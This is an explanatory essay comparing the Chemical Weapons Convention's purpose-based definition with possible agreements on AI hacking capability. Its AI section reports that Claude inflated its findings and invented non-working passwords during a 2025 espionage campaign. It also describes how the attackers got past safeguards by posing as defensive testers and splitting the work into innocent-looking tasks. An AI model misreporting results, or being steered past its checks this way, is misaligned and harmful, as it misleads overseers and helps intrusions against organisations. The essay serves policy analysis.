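# The Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion as a model for AI cyber agreements

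## Why compare AI hacking capability with chemical weapons?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the treaty that bans chemical weapons. States began signing it in 1993, it entered into force in 1997, and nearly every country now belongs to it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the treaty and inspects its members' chemical plants. Factories need many of the chemicals that armies have used as poisons, so the drafters wrote a rule based on purpose. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone makes, keeps or uses it for a purpose that the treaty does not prohibit. Specialists call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

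Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar drafting problem. The best AI systems can now find software flaws and break into computer networks with little human help, and security teams use the same systems to repair software before anyone attacks it. If governments wanted to outlaw AI-run attacks on hospitals or power grids without outlawing this repair work, they could use the chemical treaty as an example of how to write the ban. They have applied that treaty for almost thirty years.

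### One flaw, two uses

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software on most of the world's servers. Anthropic said the model had also worked out how to chain the flaws together so that a person with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine.

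A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse software, and an exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of it. The response to the Linux flaws was routine. Anthropic reported them, the maintainers fixed the code, and any server that installs the fix (a patch) is safe from exploits that rely on those flaws.

If a criminal gang had run the same search first, it would have found the same flaws and built the same exploit. It could then have logged in to a company's server with a junior employee's stolen password, used the exploit to take over the machine, and copied the customer database. That would be an intrusion, meaning entry into a computer system without the owner's permission. The technical work in the two stories is identical until someone decides whether to write to the maintainers or attack. Even building the exploit doesn't distinguish the gang from defenders, who often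 build one to prove that a flaw is serious.

Mythos Preview found and chained the flaws as an AI agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) defines agents as systems that can run for long periods and complete complex tasks largely without human intervention. While a chatbot might explain how kernel flaws work, an agent can run a scanning tool, read the output, write an exploit, and improve it if it fails.

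### What AI systems can do now

Anthropic believes the first large cyberattack to run mostly without people took place in 2025. In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent, and traced it to a group that it judged with high confidence to be working for the Chinese state. The group had targeted roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. Anthropic banned the accounts and disclosed the campaign in November.

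People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic's full report on the campaign gives rough times for one intrusion, in which the AI worked for one to four hours and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. The company estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

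That figure is Anthropic's estimate about its own product, and some details in the report are less impressive. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The group wrote little new attack software. It relied on free network scanners and password crackers, which professional security testers also use, and put its effort into connecting them to Claude.

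Claude Mythos Preview followed on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic gave access, for defensive work only, to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By then the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

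For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing the details. The precaution makes sense because a description of an unpatched flaw gives an attacker most of what they need. In October 2026, Anthropic widened access to its strongest cyber models, with three tiers for qualified security professionals.

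A company has reasons to overstate what its own model can do, so outside tests are stronger evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported its results on Mythos Preview in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one of its two kinds of test, capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level challenges, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

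The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to complete a long sequence of steps. The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. In further tests by the institute, a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

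These ranges were easy targets in some respects, because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a foothold, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

The pace of change may matter more to a treaty drafter than any single score. One way to measure it is to track the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, counted in the time they would take a person. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, at an 80 percent success rate. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin. At the February rate, the length would double about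 five times during a two-year negotiation.

The AI Security Institute's newest results, dated 1 December 2026, come from a harder range called "Zero Energy", which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the detailed numbers. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, and its median run took 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra, its immediate predecessor, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive said they had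 expected it to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

Some features of the test weaken this result a little. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same behaviour from the released versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test may therefore have been somewhat easier than its designers intended.

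*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test by the security company Irregular, supports the same conclusion. The model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets but had no success against fully hardened ones. It averaged 100 percent on simulated network attacks but only 52 percent on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Avoiding detection seems to be the model's main weakness, and tests on simulated networks that nobody monitors do not measure it.

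OpenAI still places GPT-6.2 Astra at "Critical", its threshold for the most dangerous cyber capability. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The AI Security Institute said its results support the rating.

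Evidence from real attacks is patchier and has changed quickly. In early November 2026, British officials pointed to a surge in flaws found by software makers, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster and more cheaply, and that their agents were noisy enough for defenders to spot. On 1 December, ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) reported unauthorised activity in Canadian government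 networks that apparently involved AI tools.

Defenders use the same technology. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using AI models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. The problems it fixed included a cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

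### The chlorine problem

Chlorine disinfects drinking water and goes into PVC pipes. Phosgene, a gas made from chlorine and carbon monoxide, is a raw material for polyurethane foam and for the hard plastic in safety glasses. Armies used both as weapons in the First World War, and the OPCW lists both as choking agents, which kill by filling the lungs with fluid. Things with both legitimate and hostile uses are usually called "dual-use". No government would have signed a treaty that banned chlorine outright, because it would have shut down waterworks, but leaving chlorine out would have allowed armies to go on gassing people with it. A treaty can avoid both problems by banning such chemicals only when they are intended for hostile purposes.

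AI that finds software flaws looks much more like chlorine, which has many civilian uses, than like sarin, a nerve agent with practically no civilian market. A ban on the capability would have kept Anthropic's Mythos Preview away from Linux maintainers as well as criminals. Such a ban would also be hard to define. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general strength at coding and reasoning, so banning the skill would also mean banning good programming assistants.

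In one respect the case for a purpose rule is stronger in cyber than in chemistry, because a security tester has to carry out an attack, or at least rehearse one, to learn what needs fixing, while a waterworks never has to release a cloud of gas to clean water. Some of the frameworks behind the autumn 2026 attacks in Britain began as software for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. That permission made the original use legitimate, but nothing in the software shows whether it was given.

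Supporters of a stricter rule can fairly reply that AI may help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the National Cyber Security Centre, expects this because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. If Chismon is right, leaving the capability in circulation will do harm while defenders catch up. That supports controlling who gets the strongest models and when, as Anthropic has done since April, more than it supports banning the capability outright, because a ban would deprive defenders of their best means of catching up.

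### Writing the ban and checking it

The comparison with chemical weapons raises two separate questions. The first is whether a purpose-based ban on AI cyber capability can be worded clearly enough for governments to know what they have agreed to. The second is whether anyone could tell if governments were complying. A treaty could define hostile use precisely and still leave members unable to tell whether the others were keeping to it.

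The 2025 espionage campaign gives some idea of how hard the checking would be. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent on their own. This claim of a permitted purpose worked for a while. Anthropic caught them because the activity went on long enough to trigger its detection systems, and because all of it passed through the company's own service. No company can monitor an open-weight model this way, because anyone with suitable hardware can download it and run it in private. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only 6 to 10 months in 2025, and by less since.

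## How does the general-purpose criterion define a chemical weapon?

Governments have already agreed on a short purpose-based wording in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention and its annexes run to almost 200 pages, but the ban fits into Article I and the definition of a chemical weapon takes up three clauses of Article II. Most of the rest covers destroying old stocks and checking that members comply.

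Under the OPCW's official text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each member promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer chemical weapons. It also promises not to use them, make military preparations to use them, or help or encourage anyone else to do any of these things. Members must destroy the chemical weapons they own, those they abandoned in other members' territory, and the factories that made them.

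The words "never under any circumstances" rule out using chemical weapons even in retaliation. Many states had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, the older treaty against gas warfare, while reserving a right to retaliate with gas if an enemy used it first. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a guide written during the negotiations, reports that some countries used that right to justify their stockpiles. Members of the Convention cannot attach reservations to its articles.

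The ban on military preparations was more controversial. Sweden wanted it because a country that had planned and trained for gas warfare could rebuild an arsenal quickly after leaving the treaty. Critics replied that preparations were hard to define, almost impossible to verify, and easy to confuse with training for protection. The final text uses Sweden's phrase almost unchanged.

All of these duties concern "chemical weapons", so their reach depends on what counts as one.

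### Toxic chemicals and permitted purposes

Article II(1)(a) covers "toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. The definition sets no minimum toxicity and covers both natural chemicals, such as ricin from castor beans, and manufactured ones. A precursor is any chemical that reacts at any stage in making a toxic one. Chlorine is both a toxic chemical and a precursor, because it is poisonous and is used to make phosgene.

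The definition does not count harm to plants, so it excludes herbicides that harm only plants. The treaty's preamble only notes that other international law prohibits using herbicides as a method of warfare. According to the OPCW, a herbicide could still be a chemical weapon if someone deliberately used it to harm people or animals.

Without the exception, this definition would cover bleach, antifreeze and most of a hospital's medicines. Article II(9) lists the purposes that take them out again:

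- Peaceful purposes, including industry, farming, research and medicine. Water treatment belongs here.
- Protective purposes directly related to defence against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. A laboratory might make a little nerve agent to test gas masks.
- Military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on toxicity as a way of fighting. An army can store poisonous rocket fuel because it wants the thrust.
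- Law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

As the OPCW points out, the treaty contains no matching list of forbidden purposes. Toxic chemicals are therefore prohibited by default. A government that wants one for a purpose nobody foresaw in 1992 may have it only if that purpose fits under one of these four headings. The first heading is broad, since it ends with "other peaceful purposes", but a new way of poisoning soldiers would not fit under any of them.

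Article I(5) separately bans riot control agents, such as tear gas, "as a method of warfare", and lawyers have disagreed about whether these agents also count as toxic chemicals. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argue that they all do, so the general-purpose criterion applies to them in full. Matoušek reports in *Chemical Disarmament* that the separate clause is generally understood to exempt them from the definition of toxic chemicals. The first reading fits the text better, because the definition expressly includes chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation and makes no exception for those whose effects wear off quickly.

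### Intent, and types and quantities

Article II(1)(a) combines a test of intent with a test of the types and quantities of chemicals held. A stock of a toxic chemical falls outside the definition only if it passes both. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from the Indian government body that applies the Convention, explains that the second, objective test protects against abuse of the first. If intent were the only test, a government caught with tanks of mustard gas could say that it was for cancer research, and outsiders would have little evidence to dispute the claim. With the types-and-quantities test, outsiders can check the claim against the chemical and the amount held, and cancer research doesn't require tanks of mustard gas.

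The type matters as well as the amount. No waterworks needs sarin, even a gram of it.

Chlorine shows how the two tests work together. Suppose a waterworks treats 100,000 cubic metres of water a day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre. It uses 200 kilograms of chlorine a day, so a 30-day reserve is 6 tonnes. This stock isn't a chemical weapon, because the managers intend to disinfect drinking water, and both the chemical and the amount are normal for that purpose.

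If the same waterworks holds 600 tonnes, it has enough for 3,000 days, or more than eight years, so disinfection no longer explains the stock. There might be another explanation, because 600 tonnes would be a 30-day reserve for a company that supplies a hundred waterworks of this size, and a PVC factory could have other reasons for keeping a lot of chlorine. The treaty sets no limit in tonnes for chlorine, and an amount is excessive only in relation to the purpose that the holder claims.

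Read literally, the definition makes the 600 tonnes a chemical weapon even if the manager ordered too much by mistake, because the exception requires suitable quantities as well as a permitted purpose. In practice, governments would probably ask questions about the surplus rather than treat it as an arsenal. The literal reading would matter more if an individual could go to prison for such a mistake. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Meselson and Robinson, 2003) proposed a treaty that would make individuals criminally liable under the same definition, but only if they acted "knowingly". It also allowed the defence that the accused reasonably believed the conduct was not prohibited.

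In the hardest version of the example, the government secretly plans to load just the original 6 tonnes onto trucks and release the chlorine upwind of a rebel town. The chlorine is now a chemical weapon because it is no longer intended for a permitted purpose, but it is still in the same tanks and the amount still matches the plant's daily needs. An inspector who measured everything on the site would find nothing wrong. The types-and-quantities test can expose a false claim of peaceful purpose, but it can't prove that a plausible claim is true. To show that the government's claim is false, someone would need evidence of the plan itself, such as orders, witnesses or a training exercise.

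Six tonnes of chlorine in artillery shells is much easier to classify. No permitted purpose, including water disinfection, calls for putting chlorine in shells. The chlorine is therefore a weapon under clause (a), and a separate clause covers the shells.

### Shells, sprayers and other equipment

Article II(1)(b) covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause death or other harm by releasing the toxic chemicals in clause (a). Article II(1)(c) covers equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions. The NACWC points out that these clauses also depend on intent, here that of the makers. But the object itself usually contains evidence of that intent. An engineer can take a shell apart and see whether it would scatter a liquid or throw metal fragments.

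Clause (b) sets no quantity condition for munitions, so a single shell can be a chemical weapon. Permitted purposes still matter indirectly, because clause (b) refers back to the chemicals in clause (a). A police tear-gas grenade releases a toxic chemical, but it isn't a chemical weapon because the police intend the gas for law enforcement.

The definition applies to these items "together or separately", so an empty gas shell is a chemical weapon, and so is the chemical meant for it, even if the two are stored far apart. This was important for binary weapons, which hold two chemicals that mix on the way to the target to form a more poisonous one. Bernauer describes a long argument over whether the treaty should name binary weapons explicitly. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted it to, while the United States, which was developing them, said that the general definition already covered them.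 The final text mentions them in its definition of a precursor. Bernauer thought the general-purpose criterion would be the last resort if binary weapons ever came to use ordinary commercial chemicals.

Trucks, pumps and crop sprayers are not specifically designed for chemical attack, so clauses (b) and (c) do not cover them. If an army fills a crop sprayer with phosgene, the phosgene is a chemical weapon and spraying it on people breaks Article I, but the sprayer is not a chemical weapon under the treaty text. The OPCW's public explanation is looser than the text and lists among its examples of chemical weapons any dual-use item that someone uses or intends to use for chemical attack.

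### What the schedules are for

The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that set out which chemicals members must declare and open to inspection. People often mistake the schedules for the list of banned chemicals, but the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Sarin is on Schedule 1, phosgene is on Schedule 3, and chlorine is on none, but using any of the three to kill soldiers would break the treaty.

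The guidelines for listing a chemical require weighing its danger against its civilian usefulness. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that countries have made or used as weapons, or that pose a similarly high risk, and that have little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk but are not made in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may produce on a large scale, including some that armies have used as weapons. Beyond inspection, members also accept special limits on making, keeping and transferring Schedule 1 chemicals. But nobody may use a chemical as a weapon just because the schedules don't list it.

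Keeping the lists out of the definition makes the treaty easier to update. Amending the main articles requires a special conference at which no member votes against the amendment, but members can change the schedules through a simpler procedure. They used it to make changes to Schedule 1 that took effect in June 2020, without changing the definition in Article II.

Under the general-purpose criterion, the ban also does not depend on the lists being complete, which they could hardly be. Pearson's *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion* describes a British, American and Canadian task force that in 1998 identified 21 common industrial chemicals as highly hazardous if released, among them chlorine, ammonia and sulphuric acid. A second task force concluded in 2003 that about 5,000 chemicals needed a risk assessment. That same year, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board,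 a panel of independent experts, told members that new poisons, including undiscovered ones, would escape the treaty without its broad definition. The board also accepted that inspectors could never cover everything. Some dangerous chemicals would remain unlisted wherever members drew the line, and the board thought a certain amount of risk had to be accepted to keep inspection affordable and acceptable.

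### Each state applies the criterion at home

The treaty relies on its members to apply the criterion to the chemicals that international inspectors don't routinely check. Article VI (*Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) gives every member the right to make, keep, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. Article VI(2) requires each member to "adopt the necessary measures" to ensure that nobody on its territory, or elsewhere under its control, makes, holds or uses them for anything else.

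This duty applies to every toxic chemical and precursor. The next sentence of Article VI(2), on verification, covers only the scheduled chemicals and certain facilities. The waterworks' chlorine is therefore subject to the ban and to national law, even though it is not on any schedule.

Article VII requires each member to extend the ban to people and companies through its criminal law, including to its own citizens abroad. Only states can join the Convention, so a terrorist group that buys chlorine for an attack breaks the law its country had to pass, rather than the treaty. Each member also sets up a National Authority, which applies the Convention at home and deals with the OPCW.

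Members were slow to apply the criterion. Pearson, writing in 2006, found that specialists had long thought it important to do so, but few people had worked out how. He quotes a warning from 2000 by Julian Perry Robinson, who co-wrote the draft criminal treaty, that the OPCW's staff looked only at the 29 chemicals and 14 chemical families then on the schedules, so National Authorities had the main responsibility for the criterion. Britain's National Authority first gave the criterion a separate section in its annual report for 2003. By March 2006, according to Matoušek, 108 of the 178 members had passed laws to carry out the Convention, and only 61 had passed comprehensive ones. Those figures are old, but they show that nine years after the treaty took effect, most members had not fully turned its definition into domestic law.

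### Where the wording came from

Diplomats spent decades looking for a way to ban poison gas without banning civilian uses of chemicals. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, experts decided that they could not restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, because industry used several of them in growing amounts. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history on disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders's blog, The Trench, reports that some delegates suggested limiting quantities instead, but that most thought this was impractical too.

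The same difficulty came up in Geneva in 1925. The United States proposed a ban on exporting gases intended for war, and the conference asked a technical committee which chemicals the ban would cover. Zanders (2015) recounts in *A Century of Chemical Weapons* that the committee said most of them were common materials with large peacetime uses, and that making medicines differed very little from making poisons for war. Countries without a chemical industry also feared that a trade ban would leave them defenceless against those that had one. The negotiators settled for the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of gas in war but not its development, production or stockpiling.

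Zanders argues convincingly that the general-purpose criterion cannot work without a prior ban on use. Until gas warfare was illegal, a general who stockpiled phosgene for the next war had a lawful purpose, so a rule against unlawful purposes would not have prohibited his stockpile.

In May 1932 a committee of fourteen countries tried to define chemical weapons for the League of Nations disarmament conference. The League's *Report to the General Commission* (1932) records the committee's starting point, that chemicals become weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them". The committee based its definition on the effects of chemicals on living creatures. It refused to list substances by their composition, because the definition had to cover chemicals that nobody had discovered yet.

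The committee also refused to exempt milder gases. It expected soldiers to struggle to tell gases apart, so an army using a permitted gas might be mistakenly accused of using a forbidden one. Ranking gases by harmfulness would also be slow and need constant revision. The committee accepted that police could use tear gas but would not allow it in war. For equipment, it condemned only devices "specially constructed" for chemical attack, because many others had peaceful or ordinary military uses. The 1993 treaty follows the committee on all these points.

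The Soviet delegation objected that the report dealt mainly with use in wartime, which the Geneva Protocol already covered, when the urgent task was to stop countries preparing for chemical war in peacetime. A British draft of March 1933 tried to do that. It would have banned substances suited only to chemical warfare, except in the amounts needed for protective experiments, medical research and laboratory work. For substances with both peaceful and military uses, it would have banned possession "with intent to use" them illegally. The disarmament conference ended in 1934 without a treaty, but the draft contained both halves of the modern criterion. It applied the quantity test to pure war gases and the intent test to dual-use chemicals, whereas the Convention applies both tests to both kinds of chemical.

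The idea appeared again in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. Meselson and Robinson quote its first article, which bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive medicine, protection or other peaceful purposes. The wording is close to the chemical treaty's, but the clause on agents does not mention intent. The test is only whether a peaceful purpose justifies what a country holds. Intent appears only in the next clause, which covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

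Read literally, the biological treaty would let the waterworks manager keep the chlorine he secretly plans to use in an attack, because a peaceful purpose could justify holding 6 tonnes of it, whereas the chemical treaty would not. A government could argue that holdings meant for attack have no peaceful justification, whatever their size, and this is the natural reading of the biological treaty's aim. The chemical treaty's negotiators settled the point by adding the word "intended".

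The biological treaty also committed its members to keep negotiating a chemical one, which took another twenty years. One reason, according to Bernauer, is that countries such as the United States and Britain would not accept a chemical ban as simple as the biological one. Generals thought germs too unpredictable to be of much use on a battlefield, but armies had repeatedly used gas.

By 1989 the draft contained the purpose and quantity tests, but it still divided toxic chemicals into "super-toxic lethal", "other lethal" and "other harmful" ones. China complained that the draft did not reflect the general-purpose criterion well enough and proposed the term "chemical warfare agent", but no other delegation supported the proposal. In August 1992 the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) contained the final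 wording of Articles I and II, and the definition no longer graded chemicals by toxicity.

Meselson and Robinson, who worked in the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, describe the criterion as a way to prohibit activities "undertaken with hostile intent" while leaving peaceful and protective ones alone. That summarizes its aim well, but the Convention's text is stricter because an accuser does not have to prove hostility. A government that holds tonnes of nerve agent with no plans for it is still in breach, because it does not hold the agent for one of the four permitted purposes.

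## How has the criterion worked in disputed cases?

### A nerve agent on no list

On 4 March 2018, in the English city of Salisbury, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent that was not on any of the Convention's schedules. It was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. A second poisoning with the same chemical in nearby Amesbury that June was fatal.

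*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes the diplomacy that followed. Britain told the OPCW's governing body, the Executive Council, that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either by planning the attack or by losing control of its own materials. Russia called the accusation unfounded. Laboratories working for the OPCW then confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

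Russia denied involvement in the March 2018 Salisbury poisoning rather than arguing that the nerve agent was legal because it was unlisted. That defence would have failed, because assassination is not among the treaty's permitted purposes. If the treaty had banned only listed chemicals, the agent would not have been banned until June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

Specialists had heard of Novichoks long before Salisbury. Books and articles gave conflicting chemical structures for them, and when the OPCW's scientific advisers looked into the subject in 2011, they had no way to confirm any of the structures. Shang, Novossiolova and colleagues (2021), in *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19*, add that the treaty's negotiators left the agents off the schedules to keep them from becoming a sticking point. The negotiators could do that because the treaty's definition of a chemical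 weapon covered the agents anyway.

Adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1 took just over a year. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two broad families of molecules in October 2018. Russia proposed five narrower groups in November, one of which came from patents held by the US Army. The Executive Council backed the first proposal in January 2019 and rejected Russia's in February, largely because OPCW staff found that one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia and Burundi then objected, which sent both proposals to the annual conference of all members. Russia dropped the disputed group, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. According to Chemistry World, members had never added a chemical to the schedules before.

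Listing the Salisbury agent made it subject to declarations and inspections. Until then, a defence laboratory could make a few grams to test antidotes without its government telling anyone. From 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), the government had to declare the laboratory, report each year what it had made and planned to make, and accept inspections. It also had to notify the OPCW of any transfer to another member. The OPCW added data on some of the new chemicals to the database that its laboratories use to identify samples.

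The new list was out of date within three months. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW found a Novichok that was on no schedule, although it combined features of several that members had just added. Kelle estimates that the two families in the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal covered some 300 billion possible molecules, not counting those with ring-shaped side chains, yet they did not include this one. He concludes that no list will ever be complete.

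Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In a statement to the Executive Council, Ukraine (2026) cited the conclusion of five European governments that someone had poisoned him in custody with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Epibatidine isn't on the treaty's schedules, but using it to kill a prisoner would still break the treaty.

The definition covered the chemicals involved in all these cases, but it could not establish who was responsible. After the 2020 poisoning, Russia proposed a visit by OPCW experts that never took place. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members sent Russia formal questions under the treaty. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address the questions.

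### Chlorine in Syria

The war in Syria tested the definition with chlorine, one of the most common industrial chemicals. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and gave up most of its chemical arsenal. As Shang and colleagues recount, OPCW investigators then confirmed several chlorine attacks between 2014 and 2018, and further inquiries traced particular attacks to air bases and military units. The Syrian government of the time and Russia denied that Syria had ever used chemical weapons. In April 2021, OPCW members voted to suspend some of Syria's rights in the organisation, a decision that The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* (2021) analyses.

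Syria could go on buying chlorine for water treatment after it joined the convention, but any cylinder meant for an attack was a chemical weapon. Nobody had to amend the treaty or decide how much chlorine a country at war may hold. The Syrian government denied the attacks rather than claiming a right to use chlorine on people, so the argument was about evidence.

The types-and-quantities test was of little help, since a few missing cylinders hardly change a country's chlorine stocks. Pearson uses Iraq under Saddam Hussein to explain why this weakness matters. A government that wants chemical weapons for retaliation needs agents that keep for years. Iraq wanted them for use at a time of its own choosing, so it could rely on whatever toxic chemicals were easy to get then. Such a government would also have no stockpile for inspectors to find if they arrived at short notice. The definition is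 therefore a good rule for judging a chlorine attack but gives little warning of one.

### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002, armed Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow and held about 900 hostages. Russian special forces ended the siege by releasing an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system. The chemicals killed 125 people, according to Quinn (2022), in *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. Russia has never fully identified what it used. British government scientists tested casualties' clothing and urine and found carfentanil and remifentanil, two anaesthetics related to fentanyl.

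The dispute was about whether the Convention allowed the Russian government to release the chemicals, not whether it had done so. Freeing hostages is police work, and the treaty permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The word "including" implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control, so a government can argue that its police may use chemicals stronger than tear gas. But the types-and-quantities test also applies to law enforcement, and it is hard to defend a chemical as a suitable type when it kills so many of the people the police are trying to save.

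Members took 19 years to settle even part of this question. In 2018, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board laid the scientific groundwork by warning that the gap between a disabling dose and a dangerous one can be very small if police spread these chemicals through the air. The board gave three reasons. The aerosol spreads unevenly, so people near a vent in a theatre breathe in more than people at the back. People also react differently to the same dose, and a frail hostage may die from an amount that leaves a gunman awake. Finally, police need the chemical to act before the gunmen can respond, which gives them a reason to release more. An anaesthetist avoids these problems by watching one patient and adjusting the dose.

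On 1 December 2021 the annual conference adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Under it, members understand the aerosolised use of these chemicals to be "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision does not address their use for other permitted purposes, so hospitals can keep using them. Because the decision rests on the current state of science, members also asked the advisory board to keep the subject under review. Quinn reports that 85 members voted for the decision, 10, including Russia and China, voted against it, and 33 abstained.

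Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, told the news agency TASS that the decision ran counter to the Convention and failed to specify which chemicals it banned. He said that about 10,000 of these substances were used in farming, medicine and other fields. His objection is weak because the decision restricts only one way of using the chemicals for one purpose, so farmers and drug makers are not affected. The Convention's own definition of a chemical weapon doesn't name chemicals either.

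The way members reached the decision is easier to criticise. Ten voted against the text, so it could not have passed as an amendment to the Convention's main articles. The majority avoided this problem by calling the text an understanding of what the treaty already meant. The ten may well continue to interpret the exception their own way, and Shulgin said Russia expected no "political and practical" consequences.

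The United States, which led the effort, was concerned about current programmes as well as the siege. Its *Condition 10(C) Report*, a regular account of other countries' compliance, describes the decision as partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. The State Department said countries could no longer disguise such work as law enforcement.

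The International Committee of the Red Cross and the University of Bradford thought the decision too narrow. They wanted it to cover other means of delivery and chemicals that act on other parts of the body. A 2014 Bradford survey, which Shang and colleagues summarise, had found that Chinese manufacturers made and promoted weapons that use such chemicals against one person at a time. The decision does not necessarily cover these weapons, because they need no aerosol.

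### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Convention lets police use riot control agents, such as tear gas, but bans them as a method of warfare. The gas is often the same in both cases, but the user and purpose differ.

One reason to ban riot control agents in war, even though their effects soon wear off, is that they can make other weapons deadlier. Western intelligence services found that Russian forces were using them to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and then shooting at them in the open, according to a Reuters story in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026).

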